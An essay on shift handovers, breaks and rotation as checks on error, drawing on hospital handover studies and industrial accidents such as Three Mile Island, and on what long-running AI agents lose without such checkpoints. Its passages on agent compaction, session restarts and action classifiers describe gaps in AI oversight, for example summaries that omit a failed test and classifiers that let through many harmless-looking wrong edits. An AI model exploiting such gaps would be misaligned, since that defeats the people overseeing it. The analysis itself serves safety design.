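# Shift handovers, breaks and rotation as checks on error, and what continuous AI agents need instead

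## How working hours create chances to check work, and why agents lose them

In workplaces that run for long hours, people work in shifts, take breaks, go on leave and occasionally change posts. Employers and lawmakers introduced most of these arrangements because people tire, need to eat and sleep, and have lives outside work. As a side effect, the arrangements create checkpoints throughout the day, which are moments when work stops or changes hands and someone can examine it before it continues. At each checkpoint, somebody may notice a mistake, or wrongdoing that the last person was hiding.

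AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They don't need meals or sleep, so the usual reasons to interrupt work don't apply. When an agent takes over a job that people used to do in shifts, the checkpoints that the shifts provided disappear unless someone deliberately restores them.

### Who looks at whose work in a day

An operator in the control room of a chemical plant might work from seven in the morning until three in the afternoon. Her shift begins with a handover (a handoff in American sources), the transfer of responsibility for unfinished work, and the information that goes with it, from one person to another. The night operator tells her which pump is out of service and which alarm has been troublesome. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides an effective handover into three elements: the outgoing staff prepare, both sides exchange the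 information the task requires, and the incoming staff cross-check that information as they take over. During the cross-check, the day operator examines the night's work. If the log records a valve as shut but the flow reading suggests it is open, she is well placed to notice the discrepancy. However, handovers also lose information.

At noon a colleague covers her desk for half an hour. He sees whatever is on the screens, but he has little reason to review the decisions she made that morning. In the accounts office, nobody covers for lunch. A clerk leaves a half-finished spreadsheet, eats, and comes back to it, so only the clerk gets a second look at the work.

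At three the operator hands over in turn. Her successor for the afternoon reads her log and questions her about it, and she has known since seven that this would happen. In August she takes two weeks' annual leave, and a stand-in runs her post, answers her telephone and opens her messages. Because he is there for ten shifts, he sees more than the state of the plant on one afternoon. He also comes across her habits, including the workaround she never wrote down and the alarm she has been silencing since spring.

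### Five things that happen at a checkpoint

These moments feel like single events, but each combines several things that could affect error in different ways:

1. The work stops. A fire drill does this and nothing more: the office empties, and nobody explains or inspects anything.
2. Someone must explain the work. A clerk who describes a calculation to a manager may hear the gap in it while speaking, even if the manager is only half listening and the clerk never puts down the pen.
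3. Another person judges the work afresh. An auditor can pull last month's file and read it without asking for an explanation, while the clerk who prepared it carries on at the next desk.
4. The usual person is absent. If a clerk falls ill for a week and nobody covers, no one judges the work, but anything that depended on the clerk's daily attention stops getting it. A forged balance that needs adjusting every evening is one such thing.
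5. The worker expects a successor to look. An employee who learns in January that a colleague will inherit the accounts in June may keep better records from January on. Any such effect comes before the successor has seen a page, and could come even if the June move never took place.

The plant operator's day mixes these in different proportions.

| Moment | Does the work stop? | Does someone explain it? | Does another person judge it? | How long is the usual person away? | Does the worker expect a successor to look? |
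|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift change | No, the plant runs on | Yes | Yes, if the newcomer cross-checks | Until the next shift | Yes |
| Lunch with cover | No | In a few words | Only what is on the screens | Half an hour | Barely |
| Lunch without cover | Yes | No | No | Half an hour | No |
| Two weeks' leave | No | Yes | Yes, day after day | Two weeks | Yes |

Medical researchers have similarly divided the handover by function. Patterson and Wears, in *Patient handoffs*, reviewed about 400 articles and identified seven primary functions, each of which implies different improvements. Most of the literature treats the handover as passing on information. Relias Media's trade report on that work, *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs*, also lists the transfer of responsibility and conversation that brings mistaken assumptions to light. Gardner (2017), in *Handoff Communications*,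 counts the chance to catch and correct errors as a separate purpose of a handover. The five-part division above is coarser because it also has to cover lunch and leave, where there may be no handover.

Hospitals that want better handovers often write a better form, which helps staff explain a case. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral (2017), in *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, argue that this is not enough for complicated patients, because the people handing over and taking over also need to rethink the case together. They cite a single-centre study in which patients whose night clinician had not treated them by day had more tests, more changes of treatment and lower mortality. An association in one unit cannot establish the cause, but it suggests that an accurate briefing and a fresh judgement are separate benefits, and that a form could provide the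 first without the second. The following sections treat the two separately, for people and for agents.

### Agents, context windows, sessions and compaction

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it. By itself, it can only answer text with text. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, briefly defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

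*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, gives an example of the loop in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Each action returns text, which the model uses to choose its next action. No person has to do anything between the request and the last test.

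All of this text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the request, standing instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of the commands it has run. The model relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and doubling the length of the history quadruples the number of pairs. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. The decline is gradual, and steeper in some models than in others.

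A session is one stretch of an agent's work within a single running context. An agent starting a new session has only the information it is given. In Claude Code, it has access to the project's files and loads the user's standing instructions and up to 200 lines of notes saved from earlier work. The previous conversation does not carry over unless the user reopens the old session.

Long tasks produce more text than the context window can hold. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces an agent's working history with a shorter summary so that it can continue. In Claude Code, the software passes the history to the model to summarize, and the agent resumes work from that summary and the five files it opened most recently. This happens automatically near the limit, so Anthropic notes that a full window does not end the session. Compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the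 conversation.

AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), an account of a talk by Lance Martin of Anthropic, gives a small example of a summary that omits a failed test. An agent changes a parser, code that interprets input, and runs the tests. One test fails on empty input, but the summary records only that the agent attempted the changes and that the tests ran. Both statements are true, so a model that continues from them has no reason to look for the failure. Martin's answer is to keep the complete record outside the context window, where the agent can retrieve the missing detail, though something must still prompt the agent to look.

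Programmers also use "checkpoint" to mean a stored copy of files or of a program's memory that they can return to. Claude Code makes one before each edit. Such a copy is called a saved state here, because a computer can make thousands of them without anyone examining the work. Saved states are also a limited remedy, because restoring a file does not undo a change the agent has made to a remote database.

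### How much work now fits between two looks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed half the time.

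A twenty-seven-hour task would take a person more than three eight-hour days. They would go home three times before finishing it, and each following morning they would have to remind themselves where they had left off, perhaps with a colleague asking how it was going.

The 27-hour figure is a time horizon, which measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate. METR (2026) had warned in January against reading horizons as the time a model runs. Models usually work much faster than people, so an agent might get through three days' worth of decisions in an afternoon. The estimates are also rough. In the same January post, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Half the attempts at a task as long as a model's horizon fail, so somebody has to find out which ones failed.

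Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that actual running times were much shorter at the start of the year. The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns were growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching but relied on noticing when to step in instead of approving each step.

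OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in which AI agents worked on whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down and yield infinite speeds. The agents proved that they can, under a smooth outside force. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. That is eleven eight-hour shifts, so a control-room post would have changed hands ten times, and each time one person would have had to tell the next where things stood.

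During those 88 hours, OpenAI's staff monitored the agents, moved agents over from other problems, replaced the model with a further trained version partway through, and used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The change of model resembles a change of shift, but OpenAI presents it as an upgrade and does not say whether the new version reviewed the old one's work. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the problem, or about 500 a minute, which is too many for a person to follow as a relief operator follows a log. Constant logging helps catch errors only if someone reads the log, so it does not by itself make checkpoints unnecessary.

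The proof did get a thorough check at the end, when a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. A flaw from the first day might have been found only then, after more than three days of work had been built on it. The detection delay is the time, or the amount of work done, between an error and its discovery. Mathematics can tolerate a long delay because a failed proof harms nobody and a computer can determine whether the proof is correct. When an agent pays invoices or adjusts a chemical process, its errors can cause harm, and a computer can't settle whether its work is correct.

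### The breaks that agents do have

Agents are interrupted when a session ends and when compaction breaks up a long one. But measured against the five-part division, these interruptions provide much less than a shift change does.

During compaction, the model stops briefly and writes a kind of explanation of its work, then continues from it, and no one else may ever see what it wrote. Starting a new session is closer to a change of shift, a comparison that Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* also makes. The new session lacks the old history, so it could in principle judge the work afresh, but it is usually told to carry on with the task and begins from whatever notes the earlier session left. No one is away in the way the operator is in August, because the same model, with the same training and often the same permissions, holds the post before and after.

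Some stops do bring in a person. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. The agent chooses when to stop, and the user judges the question it asks, which may be a small part of the work. An agent that has settled on a wrong explanation without registering any doubt will not stop to ask about it.

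An agent's work can also get a second check without a pause. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a program called a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as risky. Anthropic made this the default mode for interactive use in recent versions. The classifier may well prevent the agent from deleting a database. It probably wouldn't block forty harmless-looking edits based on a mistaken diagnosis, whereas a colleague arriving at three o'clock might ask why there were so many.

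## What a handover briefing catches and what it loses

A colleague arriving at three o'clock can ask why there were forty edits only if the outgoing worker mentions them in the briefing or she looks for herself. A briefing can reveal errors like that, but it also loses information, since nobody can pass on in ten minutes everything they learned in eight hours. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends a good deal on how people conduct the briefing.

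### A good briefing, step by step

A control-room operator might start preparing twenty minutes before her shift ends. She goes through the log, the open maintenance permits and the alarms, and lists whatever is unfinished. This exposes lapses, such as a valve she opened for a test and forgot to close, but not mistakes she still believes in. If she has misdiagnosed a fault, she lists the wrong diagnosis as a fact.

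When her relief arrives, they talk through the list. HSE recommends doing this face to face, in speech and in writing, with both people responsible for the result and the content based on what the incoming person needs to know. If she says a pump is off because it overheated, her relief will probably ask why it overheated, and she may realise she never found out.

Her relief then asks questions and repeats the main points in his own words. His questions can bring out assumptions she didn't know she was making. Repeating the points back catches misunderstandings. If she says she left the bypass open and he repeats "bypass closed", she can correct him. But he can also accurately repeat a false statement, so repeating back only tests whether he understood her.

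Before accepting responsibility, he checks the briefing against the instruments, and he walks over to look at anything important. This is the step most likely to expose an error that both of them believe. Then he says that he has the post. It remains hers until he says so, which avoids a few minutes when each thinks the other is watching.

Without training, even experienced people leave much of this out. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analysed a simulated Friday evening at a Geneva hospital. Thirty doctors each received a handover of four patients, worked the start of a night shift, and then handed six patients to a colleague. All of them asked questions while receiving the handover, but only one summarised what she had heard, and only for one patient. In their own handovers, the doctors passed on 52%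 of the items that a panel of three senior doctors considered essential, and only 37% of what they said was on the panel's list.

Supervisors had an average of six and a half more years in practice than residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, but did no better. More than half of the briefings contained no warning of what might go wrong overnight. The 52% figure depends on which items the panel considered essential, and another panel might have chosen differently. Still, individual doctors ranged from 16% to 68%, and the panel's choice of items is less likely to explain that spread.

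### What the outgoing shift knew at Piper Alpha and Texas City

Most of the accidents that HSE traces to failed handovers involved planned maintenance. That makes sense, because a half-finished repair can leave equipment looking ready to run when it isn't.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a pressure relief valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. The fitters couldn't put the valve back by evening, so they covered the open pipe with a metal plate and left the job for the next day. Their supervisor returned the work permit to the control room, but the night operators took over without learning that the valve was missing. They did know that the same pump was due for an overhaul, which had not begun.

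At about a quarter to ten the other pump stopped and would not restart, so the operators decided to bring the idle one back into service. Condensate most probably escaped at the plate. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the failure to pass on information at shift handover was one of many causes of the disaster. A list of equipment out of service would not have been enough, because the night shift already knew the pump was on it and needed to know why. The pump could be restarted safely if it was only awaiting an overhaul, but not if its relief valve was missing.

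On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a tall distillation tower after maintenance. The night operator began filling it, went past the level set in the start-up procedure, stopped the flow, and left before his shift ended. His one-line log entry did not record how full the tower was or which other equipment he had filled. The day supervisor arrived late and got no briefing from the night crew.

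The day crew then pumped in more liquid for about three hours with the outlet shut. The level instrument covered only the bottom few feet of the tower, and its reading drifted down while the real level rose. Liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and ignited. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. If the night operator had still been there, the day crew could have asked him how much he had put in. Comparing the log with the instruments would not have helped much, because the instruments were wrong too.

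Parke, Hobbs and Kanki describe a simpler case from aviation in *Passing the Baton*. In 1991, mechanics working at night removed a row of fasteners from the tail of a Continental Express aircraft, and nobody replaced them. The aircraft crashed in Texas the next day, killing all 14 people on board. American investigators concluded that the shifts might have noticed the missing fasteners if they had followed the handover procedures.

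Accidents like these show how much one missing sentence can matter, but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the thousands of shift changes at which someone forgot to mention something and no harm followed. Error counts can also mislead. Parke and colleagues cite a finding that a quarter of operational errors in some American air traffic control centres occurred within 15 minutes of a controller taking over a position. If controllers changed over every hour, those 15 minutes would contain a quarter of the work anyway, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a typical stint.

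### A laboratory test of notes, recordings and conversation

Parke, Hobbs and Kanki, of a NASA research centre, tested handovers under controlled conditions. They gave fifty recruits a repair job that nobody could finish in one shift. Each room held eight large bolts, each carrying five to eight nuts and washers in a set order. About a quarter of these parts had red paint on the inside to represent corrosion, which a worker could see only after taking the part off. The worker then had to look up the replacement in a 32-page manual and set it aside for approval between shifts, so somebody else would have to fit it.

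Each shift lasted ten minutes. The worker then had five minutes to brief a successor before moving to the next room, which used a different kind of handover. Five people worked in each room in succession, and the researchers ran the exercise ten times. After each run, they counted the bolts that someone had worked on and left wrong.

| What the worker could leave for the successor | Average number of faulty bolts, out of eight |
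|---|---|
| Written notes | 6.2 |
| Nothing except the arrangement of the parts | 4.8 |
| Written notes and an audio recording | 4.0 |
| Written notes and a video recording | 3.6 |
| Written notes and a conversation | 3.5 |

Workers briefed only by written notes made significantly more faulty bolts than those who also had a recording or a conversation. They also made more than workers who had no briefing, but that difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives no sign that notes alone helped, but it doesn't establish that they are worse than nothing. The people writing the notes did make an effort. Those who could only write produced about 390 words and diagrams each, compared with 243 to 265 in the other groups.

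The workers who could leave no message arranged the parts on the bench to show the next person what was going on. Successors with no notes may have checked the bolts more carefully than those who had a page of notes to trust, but the researchers did not test this. An AI agent starting a new session also picks up earlier work from notes.

Recordings did nearly as well as conversation, which is surprising because nobody can question a recording. Parke and colleagues infer that tone of voice and gesture helped more than questions and answers. They may be right, but the conversations weren't very good. Incoming workers asked an average of 3.7 questions per handover and outgoing workers only one, so outgoing workers seldom checked whether they had been understood. Nobody had trained the workers to repeat things back. With only ten runs, the experiment also could not distinguish 3.5 faulty bolts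 from 4.0. Its shifts were ten minutes of work with nuts and washers, so people had much less to forget than after a night in a refinery.

### I-PASS: training doctors to brief

The best-known attempt to improve handovers in real workplaces is I-PASS, a programme for hospital doctors. Its name stands for the five elements of a briefing:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is, so that the incoming doctor knows whom to worry about.
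- Patient summary: why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current plan.
- Action list: what the incoming doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor summarises the case back.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested it in children's units at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard handover before. The researchers counted errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013.

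Besides the form, the programme included a two-hour workshop, a one-hour role play and a computer course for residents. Senior doctors watched them hand over and gave feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign with posters and a logo.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100. Preventable adverse events, meaning injuries caused by an error, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Briefings still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

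Results varied widely around the average. Errors fell significantly in six of the nine hospitals. In one hospital they fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, while in another they rose from 22.1 to 26.0, though that rise could be due to chance. Without the hospital that improved most, the overall fall is about 17%, calculated from the published counts.

Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which fits the idea that a better briefing gives the next doctor a better picture of the case. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, hardly changed. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to none, and better briefings alone are unlikely to explain that drop.

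The main weakness is that the researchers compared each hospital with its own past, without a control group, so other improvements at the time may have caused some of the fall. The staggered starts make a single outside cause less likely, but hospitals that volunteer for a safety programme may well be working on safety in other ways. The nurses who searched for errors also knew whether the programme had begun. Two doctors who did not know this classified each incident, but they could classify only what the nurses had found.

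The researchers think the programme probably caused the improvement, but accept that their design can't prove it. One result in its favour is that injuries no one could have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 and then 2.8 per 100 admissions. If the nurses had searched less carefully in the second period, those should have fallen as well. A result against it is that briefings improved at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors did not fall significantly. The researchers also can't tell which part of the programme mattered, because every hospital received the workshop, the mnemonic, the feedback and the posters together.

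Better briefings don't always produce a measurable benefit for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers among orthopaedic surgeons. Eighteen months after the I-PASS programme began, eight of the nine elements they tracked had improved, but readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly. Both have many causes besides a poor briefing, so the programme could have prevented some errors without significantly changing either rate.

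### Do patients do worse when the doctor changes?

Starmer and colleagues compared trained handovers with untrained ones. They could not compare having a handover with having none, because no ward doctor can stay on duty for a whole admission. Surgery allows that comparison, because some operations end with the anaesthetist who began them and in others a colleague takes over partway through.

Surgical patients appear to do worse when their anaesthesia staff change during the operation. At the Cleveland Clinic in the United States, 8.8% of patients whose anaesthesia staff never changed died in hospital or had a serious complication. The figure rose with each handover and reached 21.2% for patients who had four or more. In Ontario, 44% of patients whose anaesthetist handed over completely died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of other patients.

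These groups differed in much more than the handover. In Ontario, the median operation lasted 275 minutes with a handover and 180 minutes without one. About 42% of the operations with a handover were urgent, compared with 27% of the rest, and far more of them were brain or spinal-canal surgery. Patients who need long, urgent operations are at higher risk whether or not there is a handover.

A complication can also cause a handover by making the operation longer. Suppose an operation expected to take two hours starts at two in the afternoon, and the patient begins to bleed heavily. The surgeons are still working at five, when the anaesthetist's shift ends and a colleague takes over. The patient later does badly. The records show an association between the handover and the bad outcome, although the bleeding caused both.

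Researchers try to remove such differences statistically. The Ontario team estimated each patient's probability of a handover, p, from recorded facts such as age, illnesses, and the type and length of the operation. They then weighted each patient who had a handover by 1/p and every other patient by 1/(1 − p), so a patient who had a handover despite a 2% chance of one counted as fifty patients. Before weighting, the average operation lasted 321 minutes with a handover and 199 without. After weighting, the averages were 207 and 200.

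Weighting shrank the gap in outcomes from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8, which is still large, at one additional bad outcome for every 15 handovers. But weighting can only balance what the records contain. The records don't distinguish an operation that surgeons expected to last five hours from one they expected to last three that went wrong and ran long. They also don't give the time of the handover, so nobody could check whether the trouble started before it.

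Adjustment made an even bigger difference at the Cleveland Clinic. After adjustment, each additional handover was associated with an 8% rise in the odds of death or serious complications (the chance of such an outcome divided by the chance of avoiding it). At that rate, four handovers would multiply the odds by about 1.36 (1.08 to the fourth power). In the raw figures, patients with four or more handovers had odds about 2.8 times as high as those with none. So most of the raw difference came from the kinds of patient and operation involved, and an unrecorded difference might account for some of the rest.

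Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, combined 13 observational studies, including these two, with one randomised trial. For death and complications together, they report a pooled risk 44% higher with a handover. That looks too high, because six of the eight studies behind the estimate have adjusted ratios between 0.89 and 1.12 in the review's table (1 means no difference). The studies' results also differ far more than chance would explain, so a single average isn't very informative.

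### Assigning handovers at random

The randomised trial in that review is HandiCAP, reported in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality, readmission, or postoperative complications*. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres to have their anaesthetist hand over during the operation or not. All the patients had serious illnesses and faced major surgery expected to last at least two hours. Random assignment should have made the groups similar in unrecorded ways too, and it meant that bleeding during the operation could not influence who was assigned a handover.

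Within 30 days, 30% of patients with a handover and 33% of those without one had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The 2.5-point difference in favour of handing over could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 6.8 points better to 1.9 points worse). Nineteen patients died in the handover group and 30 in the other, which could also be chance. Serious complications occurred in 22% of patients in each group.

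This is strong evidence against an effect as large as Ontario's, because Ontario's entire confidence interval, from 4.5 to 9.1 points worse, lies outside the German one. It is much weaker evidence against a small effect, such as the Cleveland Clinic's 8% rise in the odds, which fits within the German trial's margin of error. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group to detect a rise of that size reliably.

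The trial's conditions were also fairly favourable. It excluded operations at night and at weekends, when tiredness may matter more, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' notes on a talk by the lead investigator. None of the centres had a standard handover protocol, but the investigators told anaesthetists what information to pass on. In Germany, a senior anaesthetist also supervises three or four operating theatres at once. If the supervisor stayed when the anaesthetist in the room changed, the team kept some knowledge of the patient.

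Handovers may lose information even when a trial finds a net effect near zero. A replacement may miss a detail about the patient, but may also be less tired and notice a problem that the first anaesthetist overlooked. The trial measured the sum of these effects, which could be near zero because each is small or because they cancel out. If they cancel out, better briefings could make handovers a net benefit.

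### Wards and emergency departments

The same difficulty with long stays affects research on wards. American residents work in blocks, and at the end of each block a new doctor takes over all the old one's patients at once. Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016) studied these changes in Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *End-of-rotation resident handoffs associated with slightly higher patient mortality*, they had records of 230,701 patients at ten hospitals. The odds of dying in hospital were 12% higher for patients whose intern (a first-year resident) changed, and 18% higher when an intern and a more senior resident changed together.

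To go through a changeover, though, a patient had to be in hospital that day. Someone who stays ten days is about five times as likely to be there on a given date as someone who stays two, and people who stay longer tend to be sicker. The median stay was five or six days for patients who went through a changeover and two days for the others. When the researchers compared only patients admitted in the two days before a changeover with those admitted in the two days after it, the association with mortality disappeared. This comparison was much fairer, but it used fewer patients, so it could have missed a small effect.

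Bias can also make handovers look safer than they are. Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, studied 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that ended in admission to hospital. About half involved a handover between emergency doctors, and 7.8% of those patients died, compared with 9.4% of the others. Much of this difference comes from the most urgent cases, which made up 10% of the visits without a handover and only 3% of those with one, presumably because specialists took over the sickest patients before the shift ended.

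After adjustment, the direction reversed, and the risk of death was 11% higher with a handover. The confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 30% higher, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a fairly serious one. Intensive care admissions and length of hospital stay hardly differed. The researchers counted only admitted patients, so the results would not include the error if an incoming doctor misunderstood a case and sent the patient home.

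## How a newcomer finds errors the previous person missed

Evidence of how often an incoming doctor notices something the outgoing one missed has to come from accident investigations, simulator studies, and doctors' reports of what they found when they took over. Studies that compare patients' outcomes with and without a handover can't show how often this happens.

A newcomer can spot a disconnected breathing tube just by looking. A wrong diagnosis is harder to find, because the person who made it has often seen the same evidence and explained it away. Newcomers should have their biggest advantage in finding this second kind of error.

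### Fixation

Fixation means sticking to a first explanation of a situation after the evidence has turned against it. Woods and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, point out that the first explanation tends to be sensible, given how little people know at the start. The mistake is failing to revise it when new evidence arrives. An operator whose instruments never showed the fault isn't fixated, because they had no new evidence to act on.

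Suppose a doctor admits a breathless patient and diagnoses pneumonia. The next day the patient has a slight fever, which fits the diagnosis. On the third day the patient has a swollen leg, which would make many doctors think of a blood clot that had travelled to the lungs. But this patient once broke that leg, so the doctor attributes the swelling to the old injury. She has looked at all the evidence and had a reason for each step, but she interpreted every new finding in light of the diagnosis she already had.

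Fixation takes several forms, and not all of them look like stubbornness. *Behind Human Error* describes people who jump from one explanation to another without ever trying the right one. Others keep repeating the same action or rechecking the same reading even after they notice it isn't helping. Still others explain away each warning, so nothing seems to be wrong.

Problems that psychologists call "garden-path" problems are especially likely to mislead people in this way. Strong early signs suggest a plausible wrong answer, and weaker signs of the right one appear later. People get these problems wrong by using a method that usually works, so more training in that method may not help.

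Operators cannot reconsider everything whenever a new signal arrives. Many alarms are false, and an operator who started again with each one would never form a coherent picture of the plant. Keeping an explanation for a while is part of doing the job well, so it is hard for operators to tell when they have kept one too long.

Someone who arrives on the third day sees the early and late signs, the fever and the swollen leg, together on the chart, and he hasn't spent two days thinking of the patient as a pneumonia case. He may also find it easier to change the treatment because he didn't choose it. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe this advantage as a point of view unbiased by the immediate context.

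### Three Mile Island: the first two hours

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2, one of two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power. At 36 seconds after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators began to stop. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut down automatically, but the radioactive material in its core kept producing heat and still needed cooling.

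The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Water and steam drained through it for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that controlled the cooling water's pressure and normally had steam at the top. After two minutes the pressure had dropped so far that emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators treated it as a measure of how much water the whole system held. They had learned in training never to let the system fill up completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. So about two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, turned off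 one of the pumps and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water around the core began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose further. The operators trusted that level more than any other reading, and it indicated too much water while the reactor was running short.

The crew also had to deal with more than a hundred alarms, which went off within minutes. Two closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators, and nobody noticed for eight minutes. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion. Over the next hour and a half, the crew saw several signs of a leak and responded to each one separately.

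| Time | Sign of a leak | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | An alarm reported high water in the sump, a pit at the bottom of the reactor building | Did not connect it with the relief valve |
| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal, because steam was displacing water in the core | Did not recognise what it meant |
| From about 4:20 | Temperature and pressure rose quickly in the reactor building | Turned on cooling equipment and fans |
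| By 4:39 | The sump held more than six feet of water | Stopped pumping it out, in case it was radioactive |
| Soon after 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently, because they were moving steam as well as water | Shut them down to protect them, two at 5:14 and two at 5:41 |

The most direct clue was the temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, 200°F indicated an open valve. The readings went as high as 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered them as around 230°F and had two reasons not to worry. The pipe usually ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, and the relief valve had just opened, so he expected the pipe to take time to cool. Both reasons were plausible, and together they led him to discount the reading.

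The pattern is easy to see now because the table shows only the relevant signs and we already know the answer. *Behind Human Error* warns against deciding after an accident which clue "should" have alerted people. Still, the crew kept to their explanation despite repeated chances to revise it, which is what fixation means.

George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about a quarter to five. He noticed at once that something was odd, because he had never seen the pressurizer so full while the pressure was so low. But he didn't work out that the relief valve was open, and it stayed open for more than an hour and a half after he arrived.

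### The supervisor who had the valve isolated

After a shutdown, the plant normally called in a second shift supervisor to help with recovery. Someone phoned Brian Mehler at about five that morning. He was due to supervise the day shift on Unit 1, but had been on Unit 2 the day before. Seven weeks later he described what he did to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler*, 1979).

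Mehler saw that the pressurizer was full and that the pressure was low, at roughly 900 pounds per square inch, less than half of normal. He concluded that there were steam bubbles in the hot legs, the pipes that carry hot water out of the reactor. He had never seen this himself, but he knew it had happened once before on another shift. He could think of two reasons why the pressure wouldn't recover. Either the pressurizer's heaters, which keep the pressure up, weren't working, or there was a leak.

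He checked both. The heaters' circuit breakers had a history of tripping, so a colleague went to look and found them all closed, which meant the heaters had power. Mehler then called up the temperatures of the pipes below the pressurizer's three relief and safety valves. Two were within a couple of degrees of each other. The pipe from the relief valve that had stuck was about 26 degrees hotter. He told the shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, to close the block valve, a backup valve on the same line. Scheimann did so at 6:22, and the pressure began to rise.

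The crew later told Mehler that they had already looked at those temperatures and seen no difference between them. Mehler came to suspect that they were right. All three valves emptied into a common line, so heat from the open one could have spread back to the other two pipes. He may therefore have had clearer readings as well as a fresher mind, though the crew may also have overlooked a difference. Even if all three readings matched, the crew had good reason to be suspicious, since the pipe was far above the 200°F in the procedure.

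Ahearne's *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* gives a neater account. People who had been on duty for one to two hours had not diagnosed the problem, but a shift supervisor who arrived two hours into the accident concluded within 20 minutes that the relief valve was stuck open. The timing is roughly right. Mehler told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that he arrived at about 5:45, but also that he had been there only about fifteen minutes when the pressure began to recover, and the two statements are not quite consistent.

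Ahearne attributes to Mehler a conclusion that goes further than Mehler's own account. Mehler thought the valve was "weeping" (leaking slightly). He didn't look at the tank that collected its discharge, and the panel for the sump was behind the main console, so he didn't know that the reactor had lost more than 30,000 gallons of water. Zewe had also told him that a tube had ruptured in one of the steam generators, which gave him an explanation for some of the trouble.

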